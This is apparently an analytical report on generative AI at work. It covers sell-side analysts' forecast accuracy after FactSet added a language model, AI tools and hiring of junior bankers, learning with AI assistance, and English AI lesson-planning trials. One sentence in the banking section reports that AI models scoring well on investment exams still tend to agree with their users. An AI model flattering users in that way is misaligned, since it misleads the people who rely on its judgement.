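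The people who would have been hired next may lose more. According to a working paper by the UN's International Labour Organization, cited by Revelio Labs, the jobs most exposed to automation are a small share of employment in lower-income countries, but many are entry-level office jobs that have given women and young people a way into steady, decent work.

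## Equity analysts after FactSet added a language model

Researchers can check a sell-side analyst's work by comparing earnings forecasts with the earnings that companies later report. This is a more direct measure than the customer ratings and repeat contacts used to judge support workers. *Generative AI for Analysts* (Xue, Zhang and Zhu, 2026) makes this comparison for American analysts after FactSet, a financial data company, added a language model to its service in December 2023. Reports that drew on FactSet became richer, but their forecasts became slightly less accurate relative to other analysts' forecasts.

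### What analysts produce and what the tool does

The analysts in the study each followed about 22 companies, usually in a team of two or three people. They keep a model of each company's accounts and publish reports on it, often just after it announces its results. A report typically contains a forecast of earnings per share (the company's profit divided by its number of shares), a recommendation to buy, hold or sell, and the argument behind them. Clients also value access to a company's managers and information that isn't in the accounts, according to Grennan and Michaely's *Artificial Intelligence and High-Skilled Work*.

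FactSet's tool, Mercury, uses FactSet's databases to answer questions asked in ordinary language. For example, an analyst can ask which companies in an industry are taking on more debt and get a chart, an explanation and a way to trace the answer back to the data. Mercury can also turn spreadsheets into presentation pages and compare a company with its competitors. Existing subscribers got it at no extra cost.

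This is augmentation, since the analyst still writes the report and chooses the forecast. Mercury mostly gives the analyst more material to consider, unlike the support assistants at the US software company and Alibaba, which mostly suggested replies.

The study ends in October 2024, so it covers only Mercury's first ten months. FactSet built a larger platform around the tool that November, and Bloomberg, its bigger competitor, added a conversational AI system to its terminal in February 2026. Both systems are presumably more capable than the 2024 version of Mercury, but the study can't show whether they lead to better forecasts.

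### Comparing reports that cite FactSet

Xue and colleagues started with 162,862 reports published from January 2022 onwards. Some reports cover several companies, so the researchers counted each company in a report separately, as a "report-firm pair". They dropped reports they could not match to a new earnings forecast, and analysts who did not appear both before and after Mercury's launch. That left 46,853 pairs. J.P. Morgan and Wells Fargo wrote about 60% of the reports, so the results are most informative about large banks.

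OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini counted the sources, topics and methods of analysis in the reports. Two students checked 198 passages and found that the model had missed or misidentified about 3% of the sources, 11% of the topics and 9% of the methods. It was about equally accurate for reports with and without FactSet.

The researchers then used difference-in-differences to compare reports that cited FactSet with reports that didn't, and adjusted for the date, the analyst, and anything that affected a particular company or brokerage in a particular year.

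Xue and colleagues could see whether a report cited FactSet, but not whether anyone had used Mercury, FactSet's AI. An analyst who took a share price from FactSet's ordinary database counts as exposed to the AI, while one who pasted in text from ChatGPT doesn't. They therefore describe their results as the effect of exposure to FactSet after it added the AI.

Some evidence links FactSet citations to AI use. A junior analyst told the researchers that Mercury was practical and part of their daily work. A commercial AI detector became more likely to flag reports that cited FactSet, but this result was borderline significant, and one of two other measures of AI-like writing showed no change.

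The timing is a reason to doubt that the language model caused the increase in sources and topics. Almost all of it appeared in the first quarter of 2024, within about three months of the launch. New software usually spreads more slowly, and FactSet's preview programme for AI products had only just over 50 clients by the end of its 2024 financial year. But reports that cited Bloomberg or two other data companies showed no similar increase, so a general improvement in financial data services probably doesn't explain it.

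### Richer reports, slightly worse forecasts

These are the estimated changes in reports that cited FactSet:

| Measure | Average in the study | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Information sources | 20 | +26% |
| Topics | 25 | +24% |
| Methods of analysis | 8 | +21% |
| Published within three days of the company's results | 29% | +3.3 points |
| Relative forecast accuracy | 0.435 | −0.157 |
| Abnormal trading in the shares, per day | 0.60% of all shares | −0.127 points (21%) |

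Charts, industry topics and forecasting methods grew most, which fits what Mercury was built to do.

The accuracy score needs some explanation. It compares an analyst's error with the errors in other recent forecasts for the same company:

relative accuracy = (median error of all analysts in the previous 90 days − this analyst's error) ÷ standard deviation of those analysts' forecasts

Suppose the median error is 10 cents a share, an analyst is wrong by 8 cents, and the forecasts have a standard deviation of 5 cents. The analyst's score is (10 − 8) ÷ 5 = 0.4. A fall of 0.157 in the score would add about 0.8 cents to the error. The average score is above zero probably because newer forecasts can use newer information. After the fall, the typical FactSet report would still be more accurate than the older forecasts.

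The December 2025 version of the paper reported a much larger effect, a rise in forecast errors of $0.44 a share, or 59%. People may still quote this figure, but the September 2026 version replaces it. The old measure counted errors in dollars, so a report on a company with large or unpredictable earnings could look bad even if every other analyst had made the same mistake. The new measure compares analysts who forecast the same company's earnings, and the new analysis also adjusts for each analyst's usual performance. These changes probably explain most of the difference. In one of the new version's additional tests, the error rose by about 6% of the average analyst's error, roughly a tenth of the earlier percentage.

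Even the smaller loss might have come from how analysts used FactSet rather than from Mercury. Analysts who follow many companies cited FactSet more even before the launch. If analysts turned to Mercury mainly on their busiest days, the reports that cited FactSet would have worse forecasts even if Mercury did no harm. Long reports also have more of everything, including places to cite FactSet.

Xue and colleagues tested this by classifying analysts, instead of individual reports, by whether they ever cited FactSet. The loss in accuracy shrank to 0.100 but remained statistically significant. When they classified whole brokerages, the loss was 0.074 and borderline significant. The brokerage comparison comes closest to measuring the effect of access, because it doesn't depend on when an analyst chose to use FactSet. In both tests, the increase in sources cited in the text also shrank, from 26%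 to about 15%.

The loss of accuracy is therefore probably real, but may be only half as large as the main estimate. The fall in trading, which would suggest that investors found the reports less useful, is less certain. It disappears in both of these tests and when the researchers adjust for each month's events at the company and the brokerage. The gain in speed also disappears with the monthly adjustment.

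### Is attention the bottleneck?

Xue and colleagues argue that Mercury made information cheaper to find but gave analysts no more attention with which to verify it and think it through. In terms of the checking-cost formula, the tool made drafts cheaper and left more to check. If so, the loss should be largest among analysts who were already short of time. They compared three pairs of groups:

| Sign of a heavy workload | Change in accuracy, heavy workload | Change in accuracy, lighter workload |
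|---|---|---|
| Covers many companies | −0.174 | +0.044 (not significant) |
| Works in a small team | −0.191 | −0.020 (not significant) |
| Revises forecasts for two or more companies on one day | −0.205 | −0.066 (not significant) |

All three comparisons point the same way, but the gaps between the groups are less certain than the table suggests. Xue and colleagues used a one-sided test, which can only detect a difference in the expected direction. With the more common two-sided test, none of the three gaps would quite reach the standard 5% threshold. The comparisons also overlap, because an analyst who covers 30 companies will more often revise two forecasts on the same day.

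The researchers also measured how mixed the evidence in each report was, using GPT-4o-mini to label each item as a sign that earnings would rise, a sign that they would fall, or neither. Reports that cited FactSet became more mixed after the launch, and more mixed reports had less accurate forecasts. But the mixedness score rose by only 0.016, and each full point is associated with a loss of 0.256 in accuracy, so the increase accounts for a loss of only 0.004 (0.016 × 0.256), less than 3% of the total loss in accuracy. If attention explains the loss, it must mostly be for reasons this score doesn't measure, such as the amount of material.

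Other tests make some rival explanations less likely. The reports did not become more repetitive or harder to read. The loss was no larger in reports published within three days of a company's results, which Xue and colleagues take as evidence that hasty reviewing was not the cause. But that test is weak, because an analyst could publish a week later without having checked the AI's work.

Having too much to read and checking too little have different remedies. An analyst with too much to read needs a tool that returns less or puts the important items first, while one who trusts the tool too much needs a reason to open the source. Xue and colleagues recommend both kinds of change: software that ranks and reconciles signals, and stricter review when analysts are busy or the AI finds conflicting evidence.

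### What a machine did with the same information

To separate the quality of the information from how analysts used it, Xue and colleagues also made forecasts with a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. They gave it the signals from the analysts' reports, facts about each company such as its past earnings and debts, and the average and median of other analysts' recent forecasts. They trained it on 70% of the data, tested it on the rest, and repeated this 100 times with different splits.

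The machine's typical error was about 14% smaller than the analysts'. In these tests, the analysts' accuracy fell by 0.100 after FactSet added Mercury, while the machine's accuracy didn't fall. The machine's accuracy also didn't fall in any of the three groups with heavy workloads.

A forecast is about as clear a case of judgment as there is in an analyst's job, because the analyst has to weigh everything and settle on one number. Here a simple machine weighed the information better than people did, and its advantage grew when they had more to weigh. This fits poorly with the common view that AI will gather the information and leave judgment to people. For example, Christ, Kim and Yip (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the equity research industry*, expect AI to free analysts' time for more complex analysis.

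The comparison is less damaging to analysts than it looks, because the machine's inputs included human forecasts. Averaging many forecasts usually removes some individual mistakes, so part of the machine's success comes from human judgment, which it would lose if analysts all stopped forecasting. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that the machine also had an unfair advantage. Its training data included later years than some of those it had to predict, so it could learn patterns that no analyst could have known at the time.

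The human forecasts also make the test weaker evidence about attention. Other analysts' forecasts and last year's earnings already predict a lot, so the random forest may have made little use of the signals from the reports, and its accuracy could have stayed the same even if those signals had become worse. Xue and colleagues separately checked whether the signals still predicted earnings and found no significant change, but their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a substantial decline. They could learn more by rerunning the random forest without the analysts' forecasts.

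In another experiment, Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev gave GPT-4 companies' accounts with the names removed and asked whether earnings would rise or fall. According to Christ and colleagues, it was right 60% of the time, compared with 53% for analysts. Predicting a direction is easier than predicting an amount, but the model had only the accounts, while the analysts could also talk to managers. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4.

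Machines can already turn known facts into a forecast, and may do it better than a busy person, so it seems too broad to say that judgment remains a human job. Analysts still have an advantage when the important fact isn't in the data yet, or when someone has to decide whether to believe it.

Some analysts had moved in this direction before ChatGPT. Christ and colleagues describe Grennan and Michaely's finding that, among analysts whose work was more exposed to AI, the most accurate were especially likely to leave for jobs outside research. Those who stayed did more work that relies on social skills, such as arranging meetings between investors and managers.

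### Studies that find gains

Other researchers have found that AI makes analysts more accurate. ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy from 31 March to 28 April 2023, according to *Unpopular Policies, Ineffective Bans* (2024), after the country's data protection authority objected to how OpenAI handled personal data. In *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared Italian analysts with foreign analysts who covered the same companies. During the ban, the Italians issued fewer forecasts, and accuracy fell. The effects were larger for analysts whose earlier reports looked AI-written. The gap between the prices at which investors could buy and sell shares also widened, a sign that the market was working less well.

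Xue and colleagues think the two results are compatible. ChatGPT mainly saved analysts time on routine work such as summarising, which left them more attention for other things. Mercury gave them more data, which took up their attention. The ban also lasted only a month.

A sudden ban may also exaggerate the tool's benefit. An analyst who is used to ChatGPT and loses it overnight has to change their routine mid-job, and could temporarily do worse than before they ever used it. The study is good evidence that analysts relied on ChatGPT by early 2023, but weaker evidence that it had made them better forecasters.

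In *Beyond Automation*, Shanthikumar and Yoo examined investment banks that put more money into AI. Analysts at these banks issued forecasts sooner after companies published their annual filings, and the forecasts were better and bolder, especially where private information was important and analysts could get it. The analysts also took part in more earnings calls, in which managers present results and answer questions. Shanthikumar and Yoo conclude that analysts used the time AI saved them to find information that wasn't in public documents. The results were similar after Morgan Stanley launched AskResearchGPT, a generative AI tool for its own research staff.

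*AI-powered Analysts* contradicts the attention argument more directly. It also finds that forecasts are more accurate at brokerages with more AI, and it attributes part of the gain to less decision fatigue, the tendency to make worse decisions after making many. In the FactSet study, by contrast, AI overloads analysts.

Unlike the Italian ban, these comparisons may reflect other differences between banks. Those that invest heavily in AI probably also hire better analysts and buy better data, and it is hard to adjust for all of that. The gains were also modest. Christ and colleagues, citing an earlier version of Shanthikumar and Yoo's work, report that a large increase in AI investment (one standard deviation) was associated with a 2.3% improvement in the accuracy of share price forecasts.

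Xue and colleagues also cite evidence of higher investment returns, from a study of asset management by Sheng, Sun and colleagues, forthcoming in the *Review of Financial Studies*. Returns are a different test from forecast accuracy, because an investor can ignore most companies and act only where the AI has found something useful, while a sell-side analyst has to publish a forecast for every company they cover.

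The most plausible explanation that reconciles most of these results is that AI improves forecasts when analysts use the time it saves to learn something new, and makes them worse when it mainly adds to the information analysts have to process. Nobody has tested this directly. A brokerage could do so by giving Mercury to a random half of its teams and checking its own records for which analysts opened the tool, what they asked, and how long they spent on the answers.

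### What analysts think of AI

Christ and colleagues surveyed 190 sell-side analysts at 140 firms and interviewed more than a dozen. Of those surveyed, 58% used AI at least "a little", but the average answer was only 1.77 on a scale from 1 (none at all) to 5 (a great deal). (Xue and colleagues cite the same 58% as the share who were reluctant to adopt AI, which gets the result backwards.)

The most common use was summarising text, which 56 of the 190 mentioned, followed by collecting data, which 37 mentioned. Fewer than 3% used AI mainly to make independent forecasts.

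When asked about the benefits, 33% mentioned less work or lower costs, and 25% mentioned more timely analysis. Only 17 of the 190 analysts (9%) said that AI improved the accuracy of their estimates or forecasts. Some of the 190 didn't use AI at all, but even if all 17 did, they would make up only about 15% of users. But most analysts used AI to read faster rather than to forecast, so many of them would have had little reason to expect greater accuracy.

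Concern about accuracy or bias was much more common, at 55%. Nearly as many mentioned a lack of technical expertise or support from their organisation, and 45% worried about security risks, such as leaks of unpublished research. Several interviewees had seen AI tools summarise information incorrectly. Their caution makes sense, because a wrong recommendation can cost clients money and damage an analyst's reputation.

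Finance professionals have since adopted AI more widely, but verification is still a concern. *Survey finds AI core to Wall Street research workflows* (Knowles, 2026) describes a survey of 529 people by the AI company Hebbia, in which 93% were using AI or considering it. Only 25% said their firm or team had fully integrated it, and 49% called fast verification critical to trusting its output. Hebbia sells AI to these professionals, and its survey covers bankers and investors as well as analysts, so the figures don't show how much sell-side use has grown.

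### How to evaluate an AI answer sceptically

Advice to "check the AI's work" is too vague to help an analyst who covers 22 companies. Checking involves at least three different jobs. Suppose, for example, that a company's yearly revenue has risen from $100 million to $112 million, and the analyst expects $120 million next year. The analyst asks an AI tool how the company is doing. It answers that demand is strong and that the operating margin, the share of revenue left after running costs, was 14%.

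#### Tracing a figure to its source

The AI gives the company's operating margin as 14%, but the analyst finds 12% in the company's filing. The 14% comes from a press release and is an "adjusted" figure that leaves out the cost of closing two warehouses. Both numbers are genuine, so a quick search for "14%" would seem to confirm the AI's answer. The analyst has to check what the number measures, which period it covers and what it leaves out.

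A 14% margin on $120 million of revenue gives a profit forecast of $16.8 million, and a 12% margin gives $14.4 million. If the company closes warehouses every year, the higher forecast is about 17% too high.

Mercury's links to FactSet's data help with this step only if the analyst follows them, and Mercury can link to the right document but still take the wrong number from it.

#### Reconciling conflicting signals

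Revenue grew by 12%, which supports the claim about demand. But the amount customers owe the company rose from $20 million to $26 million, or 30%. Customers used to take about 73 days to pay (20 ÷ 100 × 365) and now take about 85 (26 ÷ 112 × 365).

The analyst needs an explanation that fits both facts, whereas an AI summary might list the first as positive and the second as negative, and call the picture mixed. Perhaps the company persuaded customers to order early by letting them pay late. In that case, some of next year's sales have already happened, and the $120 million forecast is too optimistic. Or perhaps the company has started selling to large retailers, which pay slowly but reliably, and the forecast can stay as it is. The analyst can compare the two explanations by checking whether customers' warehouses are unusually full, as they should be after early orders, and whether large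 retailers have joined the company's list of customers.

More information can do harm at this step. The explanation has to fit every additional chart, and a busy analyst may settle on a compromise between charts that conflict.

#### Questioning management's account

If a finance director says on an earnings call that one large customer paid late and has since settled its bill, an AI summary will probably include this and may state it as fact, without attributing it to the director.

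The analyst can first check whether the late payment is large enough to explain the increase. If customers had still paid in 73 days, they would owe $22.4 million, so the late payment has to account for the other $3.6 million. That is plausible for a customer that buys $15 million of goods a year, but not for one that buys $2 million. The analyst can then ask on the call who the customer was and when the money arrived, ask customers and competitors whether others are paying late too, and check whether the amount owed has fallen in the next quarter's accounts.

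Managers have a reason to make their answers sound good, and analysts depend on them for access, so pressing them can be uncomfortable. A language model can suggest questions and do the arithmetic in seconds. But a model working only from the company's documents can't detect that a customer is in trouble if the company hasn't written it down, and the analyst may find out only by calling the customer.

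## Junior analysts in banks and investment firms

People who check an AI tool's financial work need to know where the figures tend to go wrong. People in finance have usually learned this by producing such figures themselves in their first years. Banks now have AI tools that draft much of this work, so they could hire fewer junior analysts, and those they do hire could learn less.

### What first-year analysts do and what the tools draft

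Most of the evidence comes from investment banks, which help companies raise money and buy or sell other companies. Their most junior bankers are also called analysts, but they work on deals instead of publishing forecasts. *Junior analysts, beware* (Lake, 2025) describes the job as research into trends, valuations and economic data, though much of it is updating charts and tables that compare companies. These go into pitch books, the presentations bankers use to win clients. Analysts also build first versions of financial models and write up meetings. They typically work 80 to 100 hours a week, and senior bankers return flawed work with a "pls fix" email, often in the middle of the night.

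The large banks first used their own AI tools to work with text. According to JPMorganChase's *LLM Suite named 2025 “Innovation of the Year” by American Banker* (2025), the bank released LLM Suite, which gives staff secure access to language models, in summer 2024. Within eight months, 200,000 people were using it to generate ideas and draft content. The bank then planned to connect it to more internal data and build AI agents.

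In October 2024, Morgan Stanley launched AskResearchGPT to search and summarise the more than 70,000 research reports the bank publishes each year (Morgan Stanley, 2024). Investment bankers and research staff can both use it, and one click turns the findings into a draft email for them to edit, according to Finextra's *Morgan Stanley rolls out AskResearchGPT to institutional securities staff*. The bank also has a tool that writes meeting notes, but built it for advisers to wealthy clients.

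Goldman Sachs gave all its staff an assistant for summarising documents and drafting, according to a memo quoted in FOX Business' *Goldman Sachs announces firmwide launch of AI assistant*. Gizmodo adds that the bank was also developing a "Banker Copilot" for its investment bankers.

Newer products take on more of the analyst's job. Rogo, a start-up founded by two former bankers, offers financial modelling, and its clients include Goldman, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo. Davies reports in *26-year-old JPMorgan analyst is now coming for Citi jobs* that Citi apparently introduced it in November 2026. In September, Lucy (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches financial tool for Wall Street bankers* that OpenAI's ChatGPT for Financial Services connects GPT-6 Astra to company data from firms such as PitchBook.

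It is harder to say how well these systems do the work alone. Goldman's chief executive, David Solomon, said in early 2025 that AI could draft 95% of the prospectus for a company's first share sale in minutes (Confino, 2025, *Goldman Sachs CEO says that AI can draft 95% of an IPO*). The head of another investment bank told Adams that Claude and Rogo do most of an analyst's tasks faster and more accurately than a person (2026, *Wall Street’s AI strategy could destroy its leadership pipeline*). These are executives' opinions rather than test results. Exam scores wouldn't be enough evidence either, since Kanokogi found that AI that does well on investment exams still tends to agree with its user. A bank could get better evidence by giving a current model the instructions and documents from past assignments, then having senior bankers mark its work alongside the analysts' without knowing which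 is which.

### How many people banks hire

The available counts show a slow decline at Goldman and little change at Bank of America. These are places for students, mostly summer internships:

| Bank | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | 3,000 | 2,700 | 2,600 | 2,500 |
| JPMorgan | – | – | 4,100 | – |
| Bank of America | – | – | About 2,000 | 2,000 |

Toulon's *Investment banks' graduate acceptance rates will soon hit 0.1%* gives the Goldman and JPMorgan figures up to 2025, and also reports that JPMorgan's student programmes shrank by 9% between 2024 and 2025. The Bank of America figures come from eFinancialCareers' *Banking MDs have cautionary words for interns* (2026). Lichtenberg's *Goldman Sachs intern acceptance rate falls below 1% for third straight year* (2026) gives Goldman's 2026 figure and reports that the bank was due to take on about 2,500 permanent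 entry-level staff that July.

Goldman has cut a sixth of its places since 2022, but AI probably doesn't explain much of this. The bank cut 150 places a year between 2022 and 2024 and 100 a year after that, when AI tools were spreading through the industry. It had also hired unusually many people during the pandemic, and Solomon says the current number matches its pre-pandemic level.

Goldman's acceptance rate fell from 1.3% in 2022 to 0.7% in 2025, mainly because applications rose from 236,000 to 360,000. The rate would have fallen to 0.8% even if the bank had kept all 3,000 places. Because places have become so hard to get, students may feel that banks have cut far more jobs than they have.

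Reports on the wider industry are also fairly positive. In April, Tran (2026) reported in the *Australian Financial Review* article *Investment Banking Graduate Numbers Climb as AI Usage Surges* that banks were using AI to get more work out of junior analysts, who still worked long hours. In November, Davies wrote that graduate hiring "hasn't fallen across the industry", but gave no count.

Analyst jobs could still be declining despite these figures. Goldman's classes include operations and technology staff, so the bank could hire fewer junior bankers and more programmers without changing the total. An internship also doesn't guarantee a job. One managing director told eFinancialCareers that the 2026 interns would be "lucky to get an offer at all". Those who do will normally start in 2027, so any cut in offers this year wouldn't appear in these figures yet.

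### Forecasts of smaller classes

Predictions of drastic cuts to junior hiring often use the figure of two-thirds. It has circulated since at least April 2024, when *Fortune* first published Lake's article, which it reissued in June 2025. The article cites a *New York Times* report that large banks were considering cutting junior hiring by as much as two-thirds. Goldman was among the banks named, and its student places have since fallen by 7%.

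The two-thirds figure appeared again in June 2026, in Fortune's *Banks lay groundwork for mass workforce cuts as AI takes hold* (2026). Debasish Patnaik, who leads McKinsey's AI consulting arm, said that banks "are cutting" junior analyst classes by up to two-thirds. That is the largest cut, which could be at a single bank, and it gives little indication of the typical cut. eFinancialCareers reported the same remark but described the cuts as something banks were preparing to make. Patnaik's business advises companies on adopting AI.

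Johnson Associates, a consultancy that specialises in financial pay, expects a smaller change. In 2025 it forecast that AI would cut financial services staff by at least 10–15% within two or three years. It also reports that employers are already reducing the number of analysts per manager, according to Chief Investment Officer's *AI and the Talent Issue*. Its founder, Alan Johnson, says firms used to start with a class of ten, of whom one became a managing director, and will now start with five. To produce the same number of managing directors, a firm would then have to promote one in five.

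Solomon expects Goldman's hiring to "contract a little" over three years, according to The News International's *Goldman Sachs CEO says AI is changing work, not eliminating jobs* (2026). A managing director quoted by eFinancialCareers predicts a larger cut, to one junior for each managing director, where there can now be four or more. This banker says the usual number in the 1990s was one or two, and that it grew because pitch books got longer. AI could reverse that growth by reducing the work each one takes, but banks could also respond by asking for more pitch books. A senior London banker in the same article expects banks to keep plenty of young people who are good with AI and to lose the middle ranks instead.

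Banks have only a modest financial reason to cut their youngest staff. An analyst costs perhaps $200,000 a year, according to the Financial Times' *Wall Street juniors should enjoy their moment in the sun*. A firm that hires five instead of ten would save about $1 million a year, while a single managing director may be guaranteed several million in pay.

### Learning to spot errors

Patnaik also calls banking "an apprenticeship business" and thinks banks will keep some juniors because they need analysts who can later become managing directors. Adams makes the same argument against cutting juniors. But juniors who keep their jobs can still miss out on the apprenticeship if they stop doing the work that taught them.

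Suppose an AI tool prepares a table of price-earnings ratios, which divide a company's share price by its yearly earnings per share. The table lists ratios of 18, 20 and 22 for three competitors and 10 for the client, so the client's shares look cheap. But the client recently split each share into two. The table uses the current price of $30, which reflects the split, and last year's earnings of $3 a share, which don't. Adjusted for the split, the earnings are $1.50 a share and the ratio is 20.

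An analyst who has filled in dozens of these tables has probably made this mistake, received the "pls fix" email, and checked for share splits ever since. A beginner who only reviews finished tables may not know to check for them. If the entry-level job shifts from gathering data to checking it, as an investment manager in Lake's article expects, beginners will need a skill that analysts have learned by gathering data.

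Routine work also gave senior bankers a reason to teach. They needed the tables that junior analysts made, so it was worth explaining the mistakes. One managing director asked eFinancialCareers why anyone would spend time teaching an intern "if Claude can do their work".

Solomon is more worried about juniors failing to learn than about this year's hiring, according to The News International. But some tedious work can be dropped. He began his own career copying securities prices out of *The Wall Street Journal* and doing calculations by hand on graph paper. Analysts no longer do this, and banks still produce capable senior people. Resizing charts probably also teaches beginners little about companies, but tracing a figure through a company's accounts teaches them a good deal. Banks therefore have to decide which tasks to leave with beginners.

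The CFA Institute, the professional body for investment analysts, reports similar concerns in *How AI is changing entry-level jobs and training in the investment industry* (2025). Jim Pyke, who runs an advisory firm, asks whether people absorb experience as well if they don't have to earn it "the hard way". The article relies on interviews and outside research, including a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which people who wrote essays with AI showed less brain activity and had trouble quoting their own work. This evidence falls well short of showing that a junior analyst will miss an error in a table.

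### Experiments on learning with AI

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on whether people do worse without AI after using it. In the first experiment, 354 Americans solved fraction problems online. A randomly chosen group had a GPT-5 assistant for the first 12 problems. The assistant already had the solutions, so participants could just type "answer?". The researchers then removed it without warning and set three more problems. People who had used the assistant solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while people who had worked alone throughout solved 74% and skipped 11%.

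A flaw in the study's design may explain part of that gap. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but participants with the AI assistant could pass that test by copying its answers. The exclusions removed 26% of the people without AI and only 3% of those with it, so the AI group kept more of its weak participants.

The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone on three easy problems before anyone got the assistant. Among the 585 people who remained after exclusions, the AI group solved 71% of the final problems and the others 77%. The gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 but was still statistically significant. The difference in skipped problems (10% against 7%) was not statistically significant.

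Liu and colleagues also asked participants how they had used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | Share of the AI group | Final problems solved | Final problems skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers | 61% | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 27% | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 12% | 89% | 7% |
| None available (comparison group) | – | 77% | 7% |

Participants chose how to use the assistant, so existing differences between them may explain why asking for answers appears to do harm and asking for hints doesn't. Those who ignored the assistant solved a share of the problems 12 percentage points higher than the comparison group did, although neither group had help from AI. They were probably better at fractions, or keener, to begin with. Those who asked for answers may likewise have been weaker. The groups didn't differ significantly on the first test, but it had only three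 easy problems, so it couldn't measure ability well.

The experiments resemble an analyst's first year only loosely. They lasted about 15 minutes, and participants earned the same whether their answers were right or wrong, while a junior banker has a career at stake and months to practise. The assistant also had the right answer to every problem, so nobody needed to check its work. Still, junior analysts who let AI do their practice probably also lose some of the benefit of practising. Over a year, that loss could grow, or analysts could make up for it elsewhere in the job.

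Support workers at the US software company seem to have learned from their assistant, but they read each suggestion while working on a real problem and saw how the customer responded. A finished valuation table shows a beginner much less about how to make one.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that workplace data haven't settled the question because records of AI use mostly show people applying skills they already have. Experiments can measure learning, it says, but not on the scale of a whole workforce. JPMorgan's 200,000 users, for example, are evidence of how quickly LLM Suite spread, but not of what new analysts learned. Based on the trials so far, the paper also suggests that AI's effect on skills depends on how people divide the thinking between themselves and the AI.

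### Using the tools to teach

If it matters how thinking is divided between analysts and AI tools, banks could set up the tools to guide analysts with explanations and questions instead of producing finished work. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier trial in which help from GPT-4 during maths practice harmed school pupils' later unaided work, but a version designed to guide them did less harm. A bank's tool could prompt an analyst to choose the share count for a table before filling it in.

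So far, much of the training the CFA Institute describes is about how to use AI. JPMorgan has required such training for every new employee since 2024, and in September 2025 Citi began teaching most of its workforce to write prompts. This takes time from other subjects. Zap Cheng of the financial technology company FIS says the company had to cut back a little on training in culture and project management.

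Vanguard, an investment company, hopes AI will free up time for training. Over the next three years, it plans to spend more of that time practising soft skills in person. Maxim Tambling, who heads its staff development, also sees potential in AI that finds gaps in each person's knowledge and recommends training to fill them. The CFA Institute mentions an experiment suggesting that AI-based training can be more engaging than traditional methods, but people can enjoy a course without learning much from it.

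None of this replaces practice in building a table and finding its errors. A bank could keep that practice for a random half of its new analysts by having them build their first few models by hand and then compare them with the AI's versions. The other half would only review the AI's work. Six months later, the bank could give both groups tables with planted errors and count how many each group finds. It would also need to record the extra hours, since the analysts who build models by hand will finish less work in the meantime.

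## Two trials of AI lesson planning in English schools

New teachers, like junior analysts, learn part of their job by making things from scratch, and AI tools can now draft whole lessons for them. The best evidence on how much time this saves comes from two randomised trials in England. The Education Endowment Foundation (EEF), a charity that funds research on teaching, commissioned both, and the National Foundation for Educational Research (NFER) carried them out. Teachers reported spending 31% less time on preparation with ChatGPT and 24% less with Aila, a tool made for planning lessons. The reported saving with Aila is surprisingly large, because teachers used it for only about 7% of their lessons.

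### What the teachers used

In *ChatGPT in lesson preparation*, Roy, Poet and colleagues (2024) studied 259 teachers who taught science to 11- to 13-year-olds. For ten weeks in the summer term of 2024, about half of them prepared these lessons with ChatGPT and an online guide to using it. They used GPT-3.5, the free version at the time, which couldn't generate images. According to NFER's *Teacher Choices Trial Summaries*, these teachers mostly asked it for quiz questions, ideas for activities and adaptations of existing materials. One teacher, for example, had it simplify explanations for a low-attaining class.

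Oak National Academy, a government-backed provider of free lesson materials, launched Aila in September 2024. A teacher chooses a year group, subject and topic. Aila then suggests a learning objective from the national curriculum and related activities, and the teacher refines the plan in Aila or elsewhere. According to Oak National Academy's *Aila, Oak’s AI lesson assistant*, the tool ran on GPT-4o and could draw on Oak's existing lessons, though Oak may have changed the model before the trial.

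That trial lasted ten weeks in the autumn term of 2025. EEF's *AI tool reduced primary teachers’ lesson planning time by a quarter* puts the number of participants at 464 teachers in 108 schools. (EEF's *Does using Aila, an AI lesson-planning assistant, reduce the time teachers spend* gives 86 schools, which is the number EEF had set out to recruit.)

| | ChatGPT trial | Aila trial |
|---|---|---|
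| Lessons | Science, ages 11–13 | All subjects, ages 7–11 |
| AI in the comparison group | None | Anything except Aila |
| Share of lessons prepared with the tool | About a third | About 7% |
| Weekly preparation without the tool | 81.5 minutes | 3 hours 19 minutes |
| Weekly preparation with the tool | 56.2 minutes | About 2.5 hours |
| Saving | 25.3 minutes (31%) | About 49 minutes (24%) |

The percentages from the two trials measure different effects. The ChatGPT trial compared teachers who had ChatGPT and a guide with teachers who had no guide and agreed not to use generative AI to prepare these lessons. In the Aila trial, comparison teachers could keep using ChatGPT or any other tool, so the result shows what Aila adds for teachers who may already use AI. This is closer to the choice a school faces now that most teachers use AI.

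In the Aila trial, teachers in both groups had to stay off Oak's main website, although they could reuse anything they had downloaded before July 2025, according to NFER's *Lesson planning using AI lesson assistant, Aila*. NFER wanted to separate the effect of Aila from that of Oak's other materials.

### How NFER measured time and quality

Teachers in both trials filled in a short online diary every week, recording the time they spent on preparation. The main result of the ChatGPT trial uses only weeks six to ten, after teachers had had time to get used to the tool. The diaries cover all preparation, so the savings already account for the time teachers spent checking and adapting AI output, but not for any errors they missed.

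EEF gave both results its "high" security rating, meaning it has high confidence in them. But the teachers knew which group they were in and reported their own hours, and random assignment can't correct for that.

NFER collected samples of the teachers' materials to measure their quality. In the ChatGPT trial, a panel of science teachers ranked them without knowing what the project was about, and NFER found no evidence that quality differed between the groups. Fewer teachers sent in materials than NFER had expected, and those who did probably chose their best.

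Independent teachers also assessed materials in the Aila trial and found those from the Aila group no worse. This is weak evidence about Aila's effect on quality because, if the samples were typical, only about one in 14 came from a lesson prepared with Aila. If Aila made those materials a full point worse on a five-point scale, the group's average would fall by only 0.07 points, which a panel could easily fail to detect. The ChatGPT trial is a fairer test of quality, since teachers there used the tool for about a third of their lessons.

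### A saving larger than the use

The Aila group reported saving 49 minutes of preparation time. If every lesson took equally long to plan, teachers who spent no time planning 7% of their lessons would save 7% of their preparation time, which is 14 minutes out of 3 hours 19 minutes.

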